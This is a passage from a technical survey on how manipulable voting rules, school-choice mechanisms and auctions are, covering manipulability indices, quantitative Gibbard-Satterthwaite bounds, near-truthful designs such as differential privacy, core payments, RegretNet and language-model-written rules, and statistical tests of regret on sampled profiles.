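These comparisons depend on the number of candidates and voters. With four candidates, the two-voter Borda rule is manipulable at 348 of 576 profiles (60%), up from 39% with three. Nitzan found more generally that the rules studied become more vulnerable as the number of candidates grows. The number of voters has a less regular effect. Plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking is manipulable at a smaller share of profiles with two voters (4 of 36) than with three, but Nitzan found that once the electorate is large enough, vulnerability falls as it grows further.

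### The assumed distribution of preferences

Counting every profile once amounts to assuming that each voter independently holds each possible order with equal probability. Social choice theorists call this assumption *impartial culture*. A common alternative, *impartial anonymous culture*, treats every tally of how many voters hold each order as equally likely.

With three voters and six orders there are 56 tallies. In eight of them the voters have three different favourites, and plurality is manipulable at six of those. The index is therefore 6/56, or 10.7%, compared with 16.7% under impartial culture. The anonymous model gives more weight to agreement. All three voters hold the same order with probability 10.7%, compared with 2.8% under impartial culture.

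The difference between the two models grows with the number of voters, n, because a single vote matters only near a tie. Under impartial culture, the gaps between candidates' totals are usually on the order of √n, so the chance of a near-tie falls as 1/√n. Under the anonymous model, the gaps are typically proportional to n, so the chance falls as 1/n. Going from 100 voters to 10,000 therefore divides the manipulable share by about 10 under impartial culture and about 100 under the anonymous model.

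Kelly's figures show a similar effect from allowing voters to be indifferent between candidates, which gives each voter 13 possible rankings instead of six. Counting all rankings equally, Kelly found that the two-voter Borda rule was manipulable at 42 of 169 profiles, or 25%, compared with 39% when preferences had to be strict.

Changing the distribution can also change which rule is less manipulable. Veselova (2012), in *The Difference Between Manipulability Indexes in IC and IANC Models*, compared impartial culture with a model that ignores the names of both voters and candidates. The index was almost the same under both models in some cases, but in others it differed enough to change the relative manipulability of the rules. For this reason, *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda* (2022) warns against drawing general conclusions from results such as a simulation of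 four voters and five candidates under impartial culture.

### How rare manipulation can be

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any non-dictatorial voting rule under which at least three candidates can win is manipulable at some profile. One manipulable profile among billions would hardly matter, so later researchers asked how small the share of manipulable profiles can be.

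The frequency of beneficial misreports can be very small if the rule is almost a dictatorship. The quantitative results exclude such rules by measuring a rule's distance ε from the theorem's exceptions. This distance is the share of profiles at which the winner would have to change to turn the rule into one of those exceptions. In the three-voter plurality example, the winner would have to change at 80 of 216 profiles to match voter 1's favourite everywhere, so the distance from a dictatorship is about 0.37.

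Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan began this line of work in 2008 with *Elections Can be Manipulated Often*. They defined a voter's *manipulation power* as the probability that she gains by reporting a random order at a random profile, with every order equally likely. In the plurality example, each voter's power is 96/3,888. For three candidates and a *neutral* rule, which treats all candidates alike, they proved that the voters' powers add up to at least Cε², for a constant C that does not depend on the number of voters, n. A random order reported by a randomly chosen voter is therefore a profitable lie with probability at least Cε²/n. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) extended the result to rules that are not neutral, with ε⁶ in place of ε² and a much smaller constant.

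For neutral rules with m ≥ 4 candidates, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved that at least a share

ε²/(10⁴ n³ m³⁰)

of profiles are manipulable. They also considered a particular kind of random lie, in which a randomly chosen voter shuffles four neighbouring candidates in her ranking. It succeeds with probability at least ε²/(10⁹ n⁴ m³⁴). Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the requirement of neutrality. Their bound on the share of manipulable profiles is ε¹⁵/(10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶), and the bound for a random lie is smaller by a further factor of 100nm.

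These numbers are far too small to predict how often a voter would gain by lying in a real election. With ten voters, four candidates and ε = 0.1, Isaksson and colleagues' lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles is about 10⁻²⁷. The original theorem gives a larger share, about 10⁻¹⁴, because it guarantees at least one manipulable profile out of 24¹⁰. But with 100 voters the original theorem guarantees only about 10⁻¹³⁸, while the newer bound is still about 10⁻³⁰. The results show that the manipulable share cannot shrink exponentially as the electorate grows, if the rule stays a fixed distance from the exceptions. Mossel and Rácz say their own bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them.

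If random lies succeed often enough, a computer can find a profitable one at many profiles just by trying them. Computational difficulty might then fail to keep voters honest, even under the voting rules for which finding a profitable lie is hard in the worst case. Friedgut and colleagues point out that there may still be only a few voters who can manipulate easily.

All these bounds assume impartial culture. No bound can hold for every distribution, because a distribution could put all its probability on profiles where nobody can gain. The 2008 paper extends its bound to any distribution that gives each profile at least a fraction δ of its uniform probability, but the bound is then multiplied by δ, which can be very small even when each voter's distribution is close to uniform. If each voter independently holds one of the six orders with probability 0.15 instead of 1/6, then δ is at most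 0.9ⁿ, which for 100 voters is less than 0.00003.

### Ranking mechanisms by inclusion

*School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2013) compares mechanisms without choosing a distribution over type profiles. It calls one mechanism *at least as manipulable* as another if every profile that is manipulable under the second is also manipulable under the first. The first is *more manipulable* if, in addition, some profile is manipulable under it but not under the second. This condition is stricter than requiring a larger number of manipulable profiles, but when it holds, the more manipulable mechanism has a survival rate no higher than the other's under any distribution.

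The main example is Chicago, where about 14,000 pupils applied for some 3,000 places at nine selective high schools in 2009. Applicants could list four schools, and the schools ranked them all by the same test-based score. The old mechanism first considered only first choices and filled places in order of score, then moved on to second choices, and so on. Officials noticed that high-scoring pupils were missing out because of the order in which they had listed the schools. After applications were in, officials abandoned the mechanism and asked everyone to submit a new list. Under the replacement, pupils are considered in order of score, and each gets the school she ranked highest among those with places left.

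Suppose two schools, Northside and Whitney Young, have one place each. Ana has the highest score, then Bo, then Cy. Ana and Bo prefer Northside, and Cy prefers Whitney Young. Under the old mechanism, Ana gets Northside, Cy gets Whitney Young and Bo gets nothing, though Bo could have got Whitney Young by listing it first. Under the new mechanism, Bo gets Whitney Young by reporting truthfully, and no one can gain by misreporting.

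Pathak and Sönmez proved that the old mechanism was more manipulable than the new one. To see why inclusion holds, take a profile at which nobody can gain under the old mechanism. No pupil prefers a school that has an empty place or admitted somebody with a lower score, because she could have got in by listing it first. Each pupil therefore has the best school that higher-scoring pupils left open, which is also the school the new mechanism assigns her. A pupil's list does not affect which schools are still open when her turn comes, so nobody can gain under the new mechanism either.

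The new mechanism was still manipulable because of the four-school limit. Pathak and Sönmez showed that allowing longer lists makes a mechanism of this type less manipulable in the same sense. Chicago raised the limit to six schools the following year.

Often, though, neither mechanism's manipulable profiles include the other's, and Balcan and colleagues name this as a limitation of the approach. Plurality and Borda are an example, even with three voters and alphabetical tie-breaking:

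- If the orders are abc, bca and cba, plurality elects a, and the second voter can gain by voting for c. Borda elects b, and nobody can gain.
- If the orders are bac, bac and abc, both rules elect b. Nobody can gain under plurality, but under Borda the third voter can elect a by reporting acb.

Comparing the counts of 36 and 51 favours plurality, but the inclusion test gives no ranking.

Inclusion can also give a different answer when applied to something other than profiles. One version compares rules by the set of individual preferences with which a voter could ever gain from misreporting. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) applies this version to rules that choose a point on a line from the voters' reported favourite points. With an odd number of voters, three or more, the median rule is among the most manipulable by this comparison, but it scores best in its class on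 the measure of safe manipulation that the paper studies.

### Rare large gains and frequent small ones

A more basic objection to all these measures is that they count a gain of a cent the same as a gain of a million dollars. Two variants of the second-price auction show how misleading this can be. Both have two bidders with values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

In the *occasional first-price auction*, the winner pays her own bid if the losing bid is below 0.01, and otherwise pays the losing bid. A bidder can gain by misreporting only if one of the values is below 0.01, but the winner can then save almost her whole bid. In the *blended auction*, the winner always pays 99% of the losing bid plus 1% of her own. She can nearly always save something by bidding less, but the saving is never more than 0.01.

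| Measure | Occasional first-price | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 98% | 0% |
| Worst-case ex post regret | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average ex post regret | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| Highest interim gain of any type | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The occasional first-price auction has a much better survival rate, but its average regret is three times as high. For a bidder who knows only the distribution, the two mechanisms are nearly equivalent, because she cannot tell when her rival's bid will be below 0.01 and so can capture little of the large gain.

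Lubin and Parkes conclude that counts are probably too crude to guide design, although they say counts do explain some mechanisms that organisers have adopted. In an auction, a simple fix is to count only gains above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, no bidder can gain enough by misreporting to be counted at any profile in the blended auction, but some bidder still can at almost 2% of profiles in the occasional first-price auction.

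That repair requires a scale for measuring gains, which voting and school choice often lack. Counts and inclusion comparisons need only the participants' rankings. The worst-case gain is close to 1 for both plurality and Borda, so it doesn't distinguish them, but the number of manipulable profiles does if we accept that all 216 profiles are equally likely. Chicago's officials had lists of schools but no record of how strongly each family preferred one school to another, and the inclusion result held regardless of those strengths.

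## How near-truthful mechanisms are built

Chicago made manipulation rarer by changing its admissions rule. A designer who wants to keep the gain from lying small also has more general methods. She can rely on having many participants, add randomness to the outcome, set payments close to those of a strategy-proof mechanism, or have a computer search for a rule with low regret on sampled type profiles.

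### Many participants

One trader among thousands can hardly move a price, so she has little reason to misstate her demand. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, worked out when this reasoning is correct. A consumer can generally gain by misstating her demand. But the gain shrinks to zero as the number of consumers grows, if the economy grows by adding copies of the same consumers or approaches a limiting economy in which equilibrium prices vary continuously.

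The continuity condition is needed because prices can jump. Azevedo and Budish give the example of a uniform-price auction with two bonds for every bidder. Suppose all bidders but one offer $100 per bond for two bonds, and the last bidder also values bonds at $100 each. If she asks for two, demand equals supply and everyone pays $100 per bond. If she asks for one, supply exceeds demand, the price falls to zero and she makes a profit of $100. This works with any number of rivals, so the auction's worst-case regret does not shrink as the market grows.

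To exploit the jump, however, she has to know that demand exactly equals supply. Azevedo and Budish assume that she knows at most how the others' reports are distributed. Let φⁿ(r, m) be the outcome, possibly a lottery, that a participant can expect from reporting r when the other n − 1 participants draw their reports independently from a distribution m. A mechanism is *strategy-proof in the large* if, for every m that gives every type a positive probability and every ε > 0, there is a market size n₀ such that

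uₜ[φⁿ(t, m)] ≥ uₜ[φⁿ(r, m)] − ε

for all n ≥ n₀, all types t and all misreports r.

The bond example does not count against the auction under this definition, because it requires every rival to offer exactly $100. Uncertainty about rivals' offers protects the price only if it affects the part of the demand curve that sets the price. If each rival offered $100 or $200 with equal probability, demand would still reach the supply of bonds at exactly $100, and the last bidder could still lower the price.

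In a different auction, a bidder who wants two bonds can't be sure whether asking for only one will lower the price. There are 52 bonds, and she values each at $120. Each of her 100 rivals wants one bond and values it at $100 or $60 with equal probability. The price is the highest at which demand is at least 52. Asking for one bond lowers it from $100 to $60 only if exactly 50 rivals have the high value. The probability of this is 8%, and her profit then rises from $40 to $60. Otherwise, she gives up a bond on which she would have made at least $20. With 10,000 rivals and 5,002 bonds, the probability that she can lower the price is 0.8%.

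In a pay-your-bid auction with the same bidders, an honest bid of $120 earns her nothing. No rival bids more than $100, so a bid of $101 wins both bonds and earns her $38. This lie does not depend on moving the price, so it remains profitable however many rivals there are. The pay-your-bid auction is therefore not strategy-proof in the large, unlike the uniform-price auction.

Azevedo and Budish also provide a test that settles most cases without this kind of calculation. A mechanism is *envy-free* if no participant would rather have what another participant gets. The gain from posing as another type has two parts:

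- the benefit of getting what that type gets, holding the overall distribution of reports fixed
- the benefit of changing that distribution

A participant's gain from misreporting can be split into the gain from getting what another participant gets and the gain from shifting the outcomes on offer, such as the market price. In an envy-free mechanism, the first part is never positive, and the second vanishes as the market grows. All winners in a uniform-price auction pay the same price per bond, so a truthful bidder envies nobody. In a pay-your-bid auction, a bidder who pays $120 envies one who pays $100 for the same bond.

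In an envy-free mechanism with n participants, the most a participant can gain by misreporting falls at a rate close to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many participants reduce the bound by a factor of about ten. Many allocation mechanisms break ties by lottery, and participants may envy someone with a better lottery number. If they envy nobody else, the mechanism is still strategy-proof in the large, but the guaranteed rate is only about n^(−1/4), so a hundred times as many participants reduce the bound by a factor of about three. *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (2024) uses this weaker condition to show that its mechanism for assigning university courses is strategy-proof in the large.

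Probabilistic Serial also passes. The Boston mechanism for assigning school places fails in both its classical and adaptive versions, although the adaptive version can have a positive degree of strategy-proofness. A family that knows only how popular each school is can gain by misreporting its preferences under the Boston mechanism.

Some mechanisms that are not approximately truthful can be converted into mechanisms that are. The halving auction, which played each bidder's equilibrium strategy for her, required the designer to know the prior. Azevedo and Budish's construction instead estimates the prior from the reports, computes each participant's equilibrium strategy under that estimate, and plays it for her. In a large market, one false report hardly changes the estimate, so a participant does about as well as she can by reporting her true type. The outcomes approximate those of the original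 equilibrium, as long as those outcomes vary continuously with what participants believe about one another.

Strategy-proofness in the large is a property of the limit as the market grows. The necessary market size n₀ can depend on the distribution, so the organiser of an auction with 30 bidders cannot work out from the definition alone how much a bidder could gain by misreporting. The bond-auction model keeps each bidder's maximum demand fixed as the market grows, which excludes a bank that always wants a tenth of the issue. Azevedo and Budish consider their assumption of a finite number of types an important limitation, because in a matching market the number of possible preference orders grows with the number of potential partners.

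### Added randomness

A designer can also limit the influence of each report directly, by making the outcome partly random. McSherry and Talwar's *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* borrowed this method from research on publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data. A mechanism is *ε-differentially private* if changing one person's report multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, which is close to 1 when ε is small.

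The *exponential mechanism* gives better outcomes a higher probability. In a vote, it selects each option with a probability proportional to e^(ε × votes/2). If ε = 0.1 and one of three options leads each of the others by 100 votes, its weight is e⁵, or about 148.4, times each of theirs, so it wins with probability 148.4/150.4, or about 98.7%.

A voter who changes her vote moves one vote from one option to another. Each option's weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of the weights. An option's probability is its weight divided by that sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) × e^(ε/2) = e^ε.

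The limit on the gain from lying follows in two steps. Let p(s) be the probability of outcome s if the voter is honest and q(s) the probability if she lies, and let her utility u(s) lie between 0 and 1. Since q(s) is at most e^ε p(s) for every outcome,

Σ q(s)u(s) ≤ e^ε Σ p(s)u(s).

Subtracting her honest utility from both sides shows that lying gains her at most (e^ε − 1) Σ p(s)u(s). This is no more than e^ε − 1, because her expected utility cannot exceed 1.

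For ε = 0.1 the limit is about 0.105. It holds at every type profile and requires no prior. The actual gain is often much smaller. If two options are tied and a voter's favourite is 100 votes behind them, switching her vote to whichever of the two she prefers raises her expected utility by at most about 0.012. The limit is weaker against groups, since k people who change their reports together can change a probability by a factor of e^(kε). Three colluding voters could gain at most 0.35 each. For seven, the formula gives more than 1, so it no longer limits the gain.

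Truthfulness of this kind comes at the expense of accuracy. With ε = 0.1, an option only 10 votes ahead of two others wins just 45% of the time. Lowering ε to 0.01 would reduce the limit on gains to about 0.01, but then even a lead of 100 votes would win only 45% of the time. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, give a general formula for the loss. Suppose the designer's objective takes values between 0 and 1, there are |S| options, and one of n people can change the value of an option by at most d/n. If everyone is honest and n is not too small, the expected value falls short of the best possible by at most

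(4d/nε) ln(nε|S|/2d).

When the objective is an option's share of the vote, d is 1. For three options and ε = 0.1, the formula allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points with 1,000 voters and 3 points with 10,000.

The proof of the limit on gains does not depend on the voter being honest. It works equally well if p comes from any other report, so every report, even a vote for her least favourite option, is within e^ε − 1 of the best one. Nissim and colleagues object that truth may then have no advantage over any other strategy. A particular lie can even be a dominant strategy and can lead to a bad outcome if everyone uses it.

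A near-truthful mechanism can produce a poor outcome when many people misreport. For example, a monopolist uses the exponential mechanism to choose between prices of $1 and $2, aiming for the most revenue according to buyers' reported values. Every buyer values the product at $2. A buyer who reports $1 lowers the predicted revenue at the $2 price and leaves it unchanged at the $1 price, so she always makes the lower price more likely. She gains very little by this, but if there are many buyers and all of them do it, the monopolist will almost certainly charge $1 and earn half of what was possible.

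Nissim and colleagues repair the mechanism with a lottery. With probability 1 − q, the designer runs the exponential mechanism. With probability q, she ignores the reports and picks an option at random, then requires each person to make the choice that would be best for the type they reported. In this second case, a lie doesn't affect which option she picks, but it can force the liar into a choice that isn't the best one for their true type.

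One of their examples is a government that can fund two of three retraining programmes, after which each person attends whichever funded programme she prefers. Let her utilities be 1, 2/3 and 1/3. In the random branch, the government draws a pair of programmes and sends each person to the one she ranked higher. Any false ranking puts at least one pair in the wrong order. The government draws that pair with probability 1/3, and the liar then loses at least 1/3, so lying costs her at least 1/9 on average in this branch. In the exponential branch, lying gains her less than 2ε, a slightly looser limit that holds for ε below 1. Truth is therefore strictly better than any lie if

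q/9 ≥ 2ε.

With ε = 0.001, q = 1.8% is enough. With a million participants, average utility is then at most about 0.05 below the best possible. The repaired mechanism is exactly strategy-proof, and in general its shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(ln n/n).

The repair works only if people still have a choice to make after the designer selects an option, and if the designer can force that choice on them. An ordinary vote offers no such choice. The designer could instead let a randomly chosen voter pick the winner, which also encourages honesty, but Nissim and colleagues note that the guaranteed loss from lying then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Their proof would then require nε to be below 1/2. At that level, even an option with every vote would have only about 1.28 times the weight of an option with none, so the vote would be close to a random draw.

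Payments can also make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful when the objective is the participants' total value, as *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) shows. The paper points out that the conversion by Nissim and colleagues gives up the mechanism's privacy.

### Core-selecting payments

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction to several items, is both efficient and strategy-proof. It gives the items to the bidders who together value them most, and charges each winner the amount by which her presence reduces the others' total value. These payments can be very low. Azevedo and Budish note that no other mechanism for auctions of bundles is both efficient and strategy-proof, and that VCG has important drawbacks.

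In an auction with two items and three bidders, one local bidder wants only the first item and another wants only the second, and each would pay up to $8. A global bidder wants both items and would pay up to $10 for the pair. The local bidders win because their combined value of $16 is more than $10. Without the first local bidder, the global bidder would win, and the total value to the other bidders would be $10. Her presence reduces that total to $8, so her VCG payment is $2. The other local bidder also pays $2, by the same calculation.

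The seller collects $4 for items for which the global bidder would have paid $10. The two of them could both do better by making a private deal. An outcome is in the *core* if no group of bidders could offer the seller more than she gets and still be better off themselves. In the example, the local bidders' payments must add up to at least $10. A common type of core-selecting auction finds its payments as follows:

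1. Give the items to the bidders with the highest total reported value.
2. Calculate the VCG payments.
3. Find the lowest total payment to which no group of bidders would object.
4. Among the ways of splitting that total that are in the core, choose the one closest to the VCG payments.

Here the total is $10, and each local bidder pays $5. If one of them knew the other bids, she could bid just over $2 and still win. She would then pay about $2 instead of $5, so her regret is $3.

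She could not save more than that, because a core-selecting auction never charges a bidder less than VCG would for the same reports. She does no better with any report than she would with that report under VCG, where telling the truth is best for her. Her regret is therefore at most the difference between her core payment and her VCG payment. In the example, the two bidders' differences must add up to at least $6, and splitting that total equally keeps the larger one as small as possible. At profiles where the VCG payments are in the core, the auction charges those payments and nobody has any regret.

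A regret of $3 equals the honest bidder's entire profit, so the auction is not near-truthful at this profile. Uncertainty about the other bids makes lying less attractive. If the global bidder's value is uniform between $8 and $16 and the other local bidder truthfully bids $8, the first local bidder's regret averages $2. But if she must bid before learning the global bidder's value, her best bid is about $5.33, which raises her expected profit by only $0.67, from $2 to $2.67.

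The construction breaks down when both local bidders underbid to get the full savings at once. If each bids just over $2 in the original example, their bids total just over $4 and the global bidder wins. Each loses the $3 it would have made by bidding honestly, and the total value of the outcome falls from $16 to $10. Core payments also require more computation than VCG payments because, in principle, every group of bidders could object, and with 20 bidders there are more than a million groups.

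### Training a neural network on sampled profiles

Each of these constructions begins with a rule that a person devised, but for some problems nobody has a good candidate. The revenue-maximising strategy-proof auction of several items was still unknown in 2020, even for two bidders and two items. In a 2017 preprint, published at a conference in 2019, Dütting and colleagues proposed letting a neural network find the rule. Their most general design, RegretNet, became the starting point for much of the later work. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, describe how it works.

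The network takes every bidder's reported value for every item as input. It outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item, and a payment for each bidder. It passes the numbers for each item through a *softmax*, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, which guarantees that no item is given away twice. It computes each payment as a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the bidder's expected value from the auction, based on the values she reported. This guarantees that an honest bidder never pays more than her items are worth to her on average.

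Truthfulness does not hold by construction. The network learns it from a penalty during training, which repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of type profiles from the prior.
2. For each bidder at each profile, search for a profitable misreport by adjusting her bid a little at a time in whichever direction raises her utility. The gain over honesty is her estimated regret.
3. Adjust the network to reduce a combined score for revenue and regret.
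4. From time to time, increase the weight on regret.

The score in the third step is an *augmented Lagrangian*, a standard device for turning a constraint into a penalty. With payments pᵢ and estimated regrets Rᵢ, training minimises

−Σpᵢ + ΣλᵢRᵢ + (ρ/2)(ΣRᵢ)².

The weights λᵢ and ρ determine how much revenue is given up in training to reduce regret. For example, a change to a network might raise its revenue from 0.90 to 0.95 and its total regret from 0.02 to 0.04. With ρ = 10 and every λᵢ equal to 1, the change lowers the score from −0.878 to −0.902. Lower scores are better, so training favours the change. If every λᵢ is 5 instead, the change raises the score from −0.798 to −0.742, so training avoids it.

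Curry and colleagues trained their own versions on 600,000 profiles, with 25 adjustments per search during training and 1,000 in the final test. For two bidders and two items with values uniform between 0 and 1, one network collected average revenue of 0.876 with an average regret of 0.009. That regret is an estimate, and it is too low wherever the search missed a bidder's best lie.

The network's regret is low for the prior that supplied the training profiles, but it is not guaranteed to stay low if bidders' values follow another distribution. The rule also consists of thousands of numerical weights, so a bidder cannot check for herself that bidding truthfully is in her interest.

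Later researchers have tried to fix the first weakness, the lack of a guarantee. Curry and colleagues changed parts of the network so that an exact solver could calculate its regret at a given profile. Dütting and colleagues also designed two networks that are strategy-proof by construction, but one handles only a single bidder and the other only a single item. Other work has extended RegretNet's approach to problems without payments, such as choosing where to put public facilities.

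### Rules written as code by language models

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to write mechanisms as short, readable programs. Their systems share an evolutionary loop in which a model generates a program, an evaluator scores it on sampled or simulated cases, and the best programs go back to the model as material for new ones. The systems differ in whether the loop guarantees truthfulness or only rewards it.

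In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2025), a large language model may write any rule, but a hand-written "fixing process" converts it into a strategy-proof one before it is scored. In a single-item auction, the model writes only the rule for choosing the winner. Suppose that, given the other bids, this rule lets a bidder win with bids between 0.3 and 0.5 or above 0.6. A bidder with a value of 0.55 would have a reason to bid 0.5. The fix finds the lowest price above which she always wins, here 0.6, and sells her the item at that price only if she bids above it. Her price no longer depends on her bid, so she cannot gain by lying.

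The guarantee in the code is very slightly weaker than the one on paper, because the program searches for the price in steps of 0.00001 and could miss a range of losing bids narrower than that. The fix can also reduce revenue, because the item stays unsold when the winner's bid is below the corrected price. The evaluator scores the rule after the fix, which steers the model towards rules that need little correction. In a test with two bidders whose values were correlated, the best programs earned 0.3857 on average, the same as a classical hand-designed auction. RegretNet earned 0.3878 but is not exactly strategy-proof.

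The same group also studied an auction whose organiser wants to return the payments to the bidders. Each bidder's refund may depend only on the others' bids, since otherwise she could lie to increase it. But refunds set this way might add up to more than the auction collected, so they may have to be cut, and the size of the cut depends on all the bids, including hers. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the largest cut that any bid of hers could require, given the others' bids. With four bidders and two identical items, the auction collects 0.8 on average. The best program returned 0.58 of that, or 0.59 when the model worked from a trained network's example. An earlier hand-designed rule returned 0.49.

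*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) applies the evolutionary loop to hospital policies. The model combines administrative levers from a restricted programming language, and the evaluator simulates how healthcare providers respond to each policy, subject to constraints on safety, access and distortion. The score includes resistance to strategic behaviour, but that part of the score is only as reliable as the simulation of the providers.

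*Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMMech, a system that also accounts for truthfulness only through a score. It writes rules for placing facilities along a line, where each person wants one close to her own location. A rule's score is the average distance to the nearest facility, possibly weighted to count some people more, plus a penalty of 1 if any person's estimated regret exceeds a tolerance. The average distance is never more than 1, so a rule with the penalty cannot score better than one without it. The system estimates regret from 1,000 sampled profiles, with ten misreports per person at each.

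A set of ten misreports can easily omit the best one, and some manipulable rules pass when the tolerance is positive. In one test with five people and two facilities, the chosen rule had a weighted average distance of 0.023, equal to the lowest possible without a truthfulness requirement. Its estimated regret was 0.004, about a sixth of that distance.

Another of the system's rules divides people into a left half and a right half and puts a facility at the weighted median of each. The system wrote this rule for a five-person setting, where it always selects the first and fourth locations from the left, and nobody can gain by lying. Thach and colleagues read the program and found that it fails in other settings. They place six people at 0, 1/13, 10/13, 11/13, 12/13 and 1, and give the leftmost three a weight of 5 each and the others a weight of 1 each. If everyone is honest, the facilities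 go to 1/13 and 12/13. The third person can move into the right half by claiming a location just to the right of 11/13. Her weight then moves the right half's facility to the location she claimed, which reduces her distance to it from 2/13 to just over 1/13.

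## What a random sample of type profiles can establish

LLMMech judged each of its facility rules on 1,000 sampled profiles, and researchers test trained auction networks in much the same way. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw N type profiles independently from the prior.
2. At each profile, take the participants one at a time. Keep the others truthful, search for the misreport that helps this participant most, and record her gain, or zero if no misreport helps.
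3. Mark the profile as a pass if every gain is zero, and as a failure otherwise.
4. Report the share of passes, which is the survival rate, and the average gain, which is the empirical regret.

Suppose for now that the search always finds the best misreport, so the only error comes from checking a sample of profiles instead of all of them. Real searches often miss the best misreport, and *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) warns that the estimates can then be substantially too low.

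### When every profile passes

If a share p of all profiles were manipulable, the chance that all 1,000 sampled profiles pass would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.3% this is just under 5%, so if all 1,000 do pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.3% of all profiles are manipulable. For a sample of N profiles that all pass, the limit is roughly 3/N.

An auction that runs daily with a failure rate of 0.3% still reaches a manipulable profile about once a year. Small samples can also miss fairly common problems. The occasional first-price auction is manipulable at 2% of profiles, but a test of 100 random profiles would miss all of them 13% of the time.

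The calculation assumes that the tester runs the test once. If the failure rate is 0.3% and she runs the 1,000-profile test on 20 fresh samples, she has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean result, so reporting only that result would be misleading.

### The average gain

A pass rate is not informative about a mechanism like the blended auction, which fails at nearly every profile but only by a tiny amount. The average gain is more useful there, but it is harder to pin down. If every gain lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ,

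true mean ≤ sample mean + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

The table shows this margin for 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), next to the limit on the failure rate when every profile passes.

| Profiles tested | Limit on failure rate if all pass | Hoeffding margin on mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0012 |

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017), which introduced RegretNet, tested its networks on 10,000 profiles and reported average regret below 0.001. Hoeffding's margin for a sample of that size is at least twelve times the reported regret. Reducing the margin to 0.001 would take about 1.5 million profiles.

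The margin is so wide because it has to hold even for the most variable gains possible, which are all either 0 or 1. As *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) points out, it does not shrink when the data vary less. Maurer (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, studied bounds that do. One such bound replaces Hoeffding's margin with

√(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)),

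where V is the variance of the gains in the sample. With 10,000 profiles and a standard deviation of 0.001, the margin falls from 0.012 to about 0.0009. Nearly all of what remains comes from the second term, which allows for rare large gains that the sample happened to miss.

A real example is the network with average revenue of 0.876 that Curry and colleagues trained for two bidders and two items. On 3,000 test profiles, one bidder's regret averaged 0.009 with a standard deviation of 0.013. The two items could be worth up to 2 to her in total, so her regret could be as high as 2, and the margins have to be scaled to that range. Hoeffding's inequality then puts her true mean regret below 0.054, and the variance-based bound puts it below 0.016.

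The betting paper narrows these margins further. It tests each candidate value of the mean by having an imaginary gambler bet against it, and rejects the candidate if the gambler's money grows past a set multiple of the starting amount. Unlike the simpler formulas, a version of this method remains valid if the tester watches the results and chooses when to stop.

In all these formulas, N is the number of independent draws. A test of 1,000 profiles with ten participants each produces 10,000 regrets, but the ten regrets from one profile depend on the same reports, so N is 1,000.

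### Why the worst type is harder

Average regret can be low even when a few participants could gain a lot by misreporting. *Conformalized Strategy-Proof Auctions* (Lotan, Talgam-Cohen and Romano, 2024) tested a RegretNet auction with two bidders and three items on 10,000 profiles. The average regret was 0.011 and the highest was 0.164. The highest regret kept rising as the sample grew.

That test shows with 95% confidence that at most about 0.03% of profiles have a regret above 0.164. It does not bound the regret at those profiles.

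To estimate the highest interim gain of any type, the tester needs to average over many profiles with the same bidder type, but if types are continuous, no type appears twice in a sample. If types are independent, she can instead choose any type, such as a value of 1, and combine it with the rivals' types from each sampled profile.

But she then has to compare many types and misreports on the same sample, and some misreports will appear profitable by chance. In the halving auction, for example, no type can gain on average when values are uniform. Suppose the sample contains four rivals, with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A bidder with value 1 who reports truthfully beats all of them and pays 0.5. If she reports just over 0.8, she still beats them all but pays only about 0.4, so she appears to gain about 0.1. Against the full range of rivals, the same misreport would lose her about 0.02 on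 average, because a fifth of them would outbid her.

Testing a limited number of pairs of types and misreports at once widens the margin of error only modestly. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a misreport changes utility by between −1 and 1. With 10,000 profiles, Hoeffding's margin for one type and one misreport is then 0.024. Covering all 10,000 pairs of 100 types and 100 misreports at once raises it only to 0.049. With continuous types, however, there are infinitely many pairs.

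### A grid of types and misreports

Balcan and colleagues handle this by checking only the pairs on a grid and then limiting what the grid could have missed. For a given bidder, let the samples of her rivals' types be v₋ᵢ⁽¹⁾, …, v₋ᵢ⁽ᴺ⁾. Their estimate is the largest value of

(1/N) Σⱼ [uᵢ(r, v₋ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)]

over all true types vᵢ and reports r on the grid.

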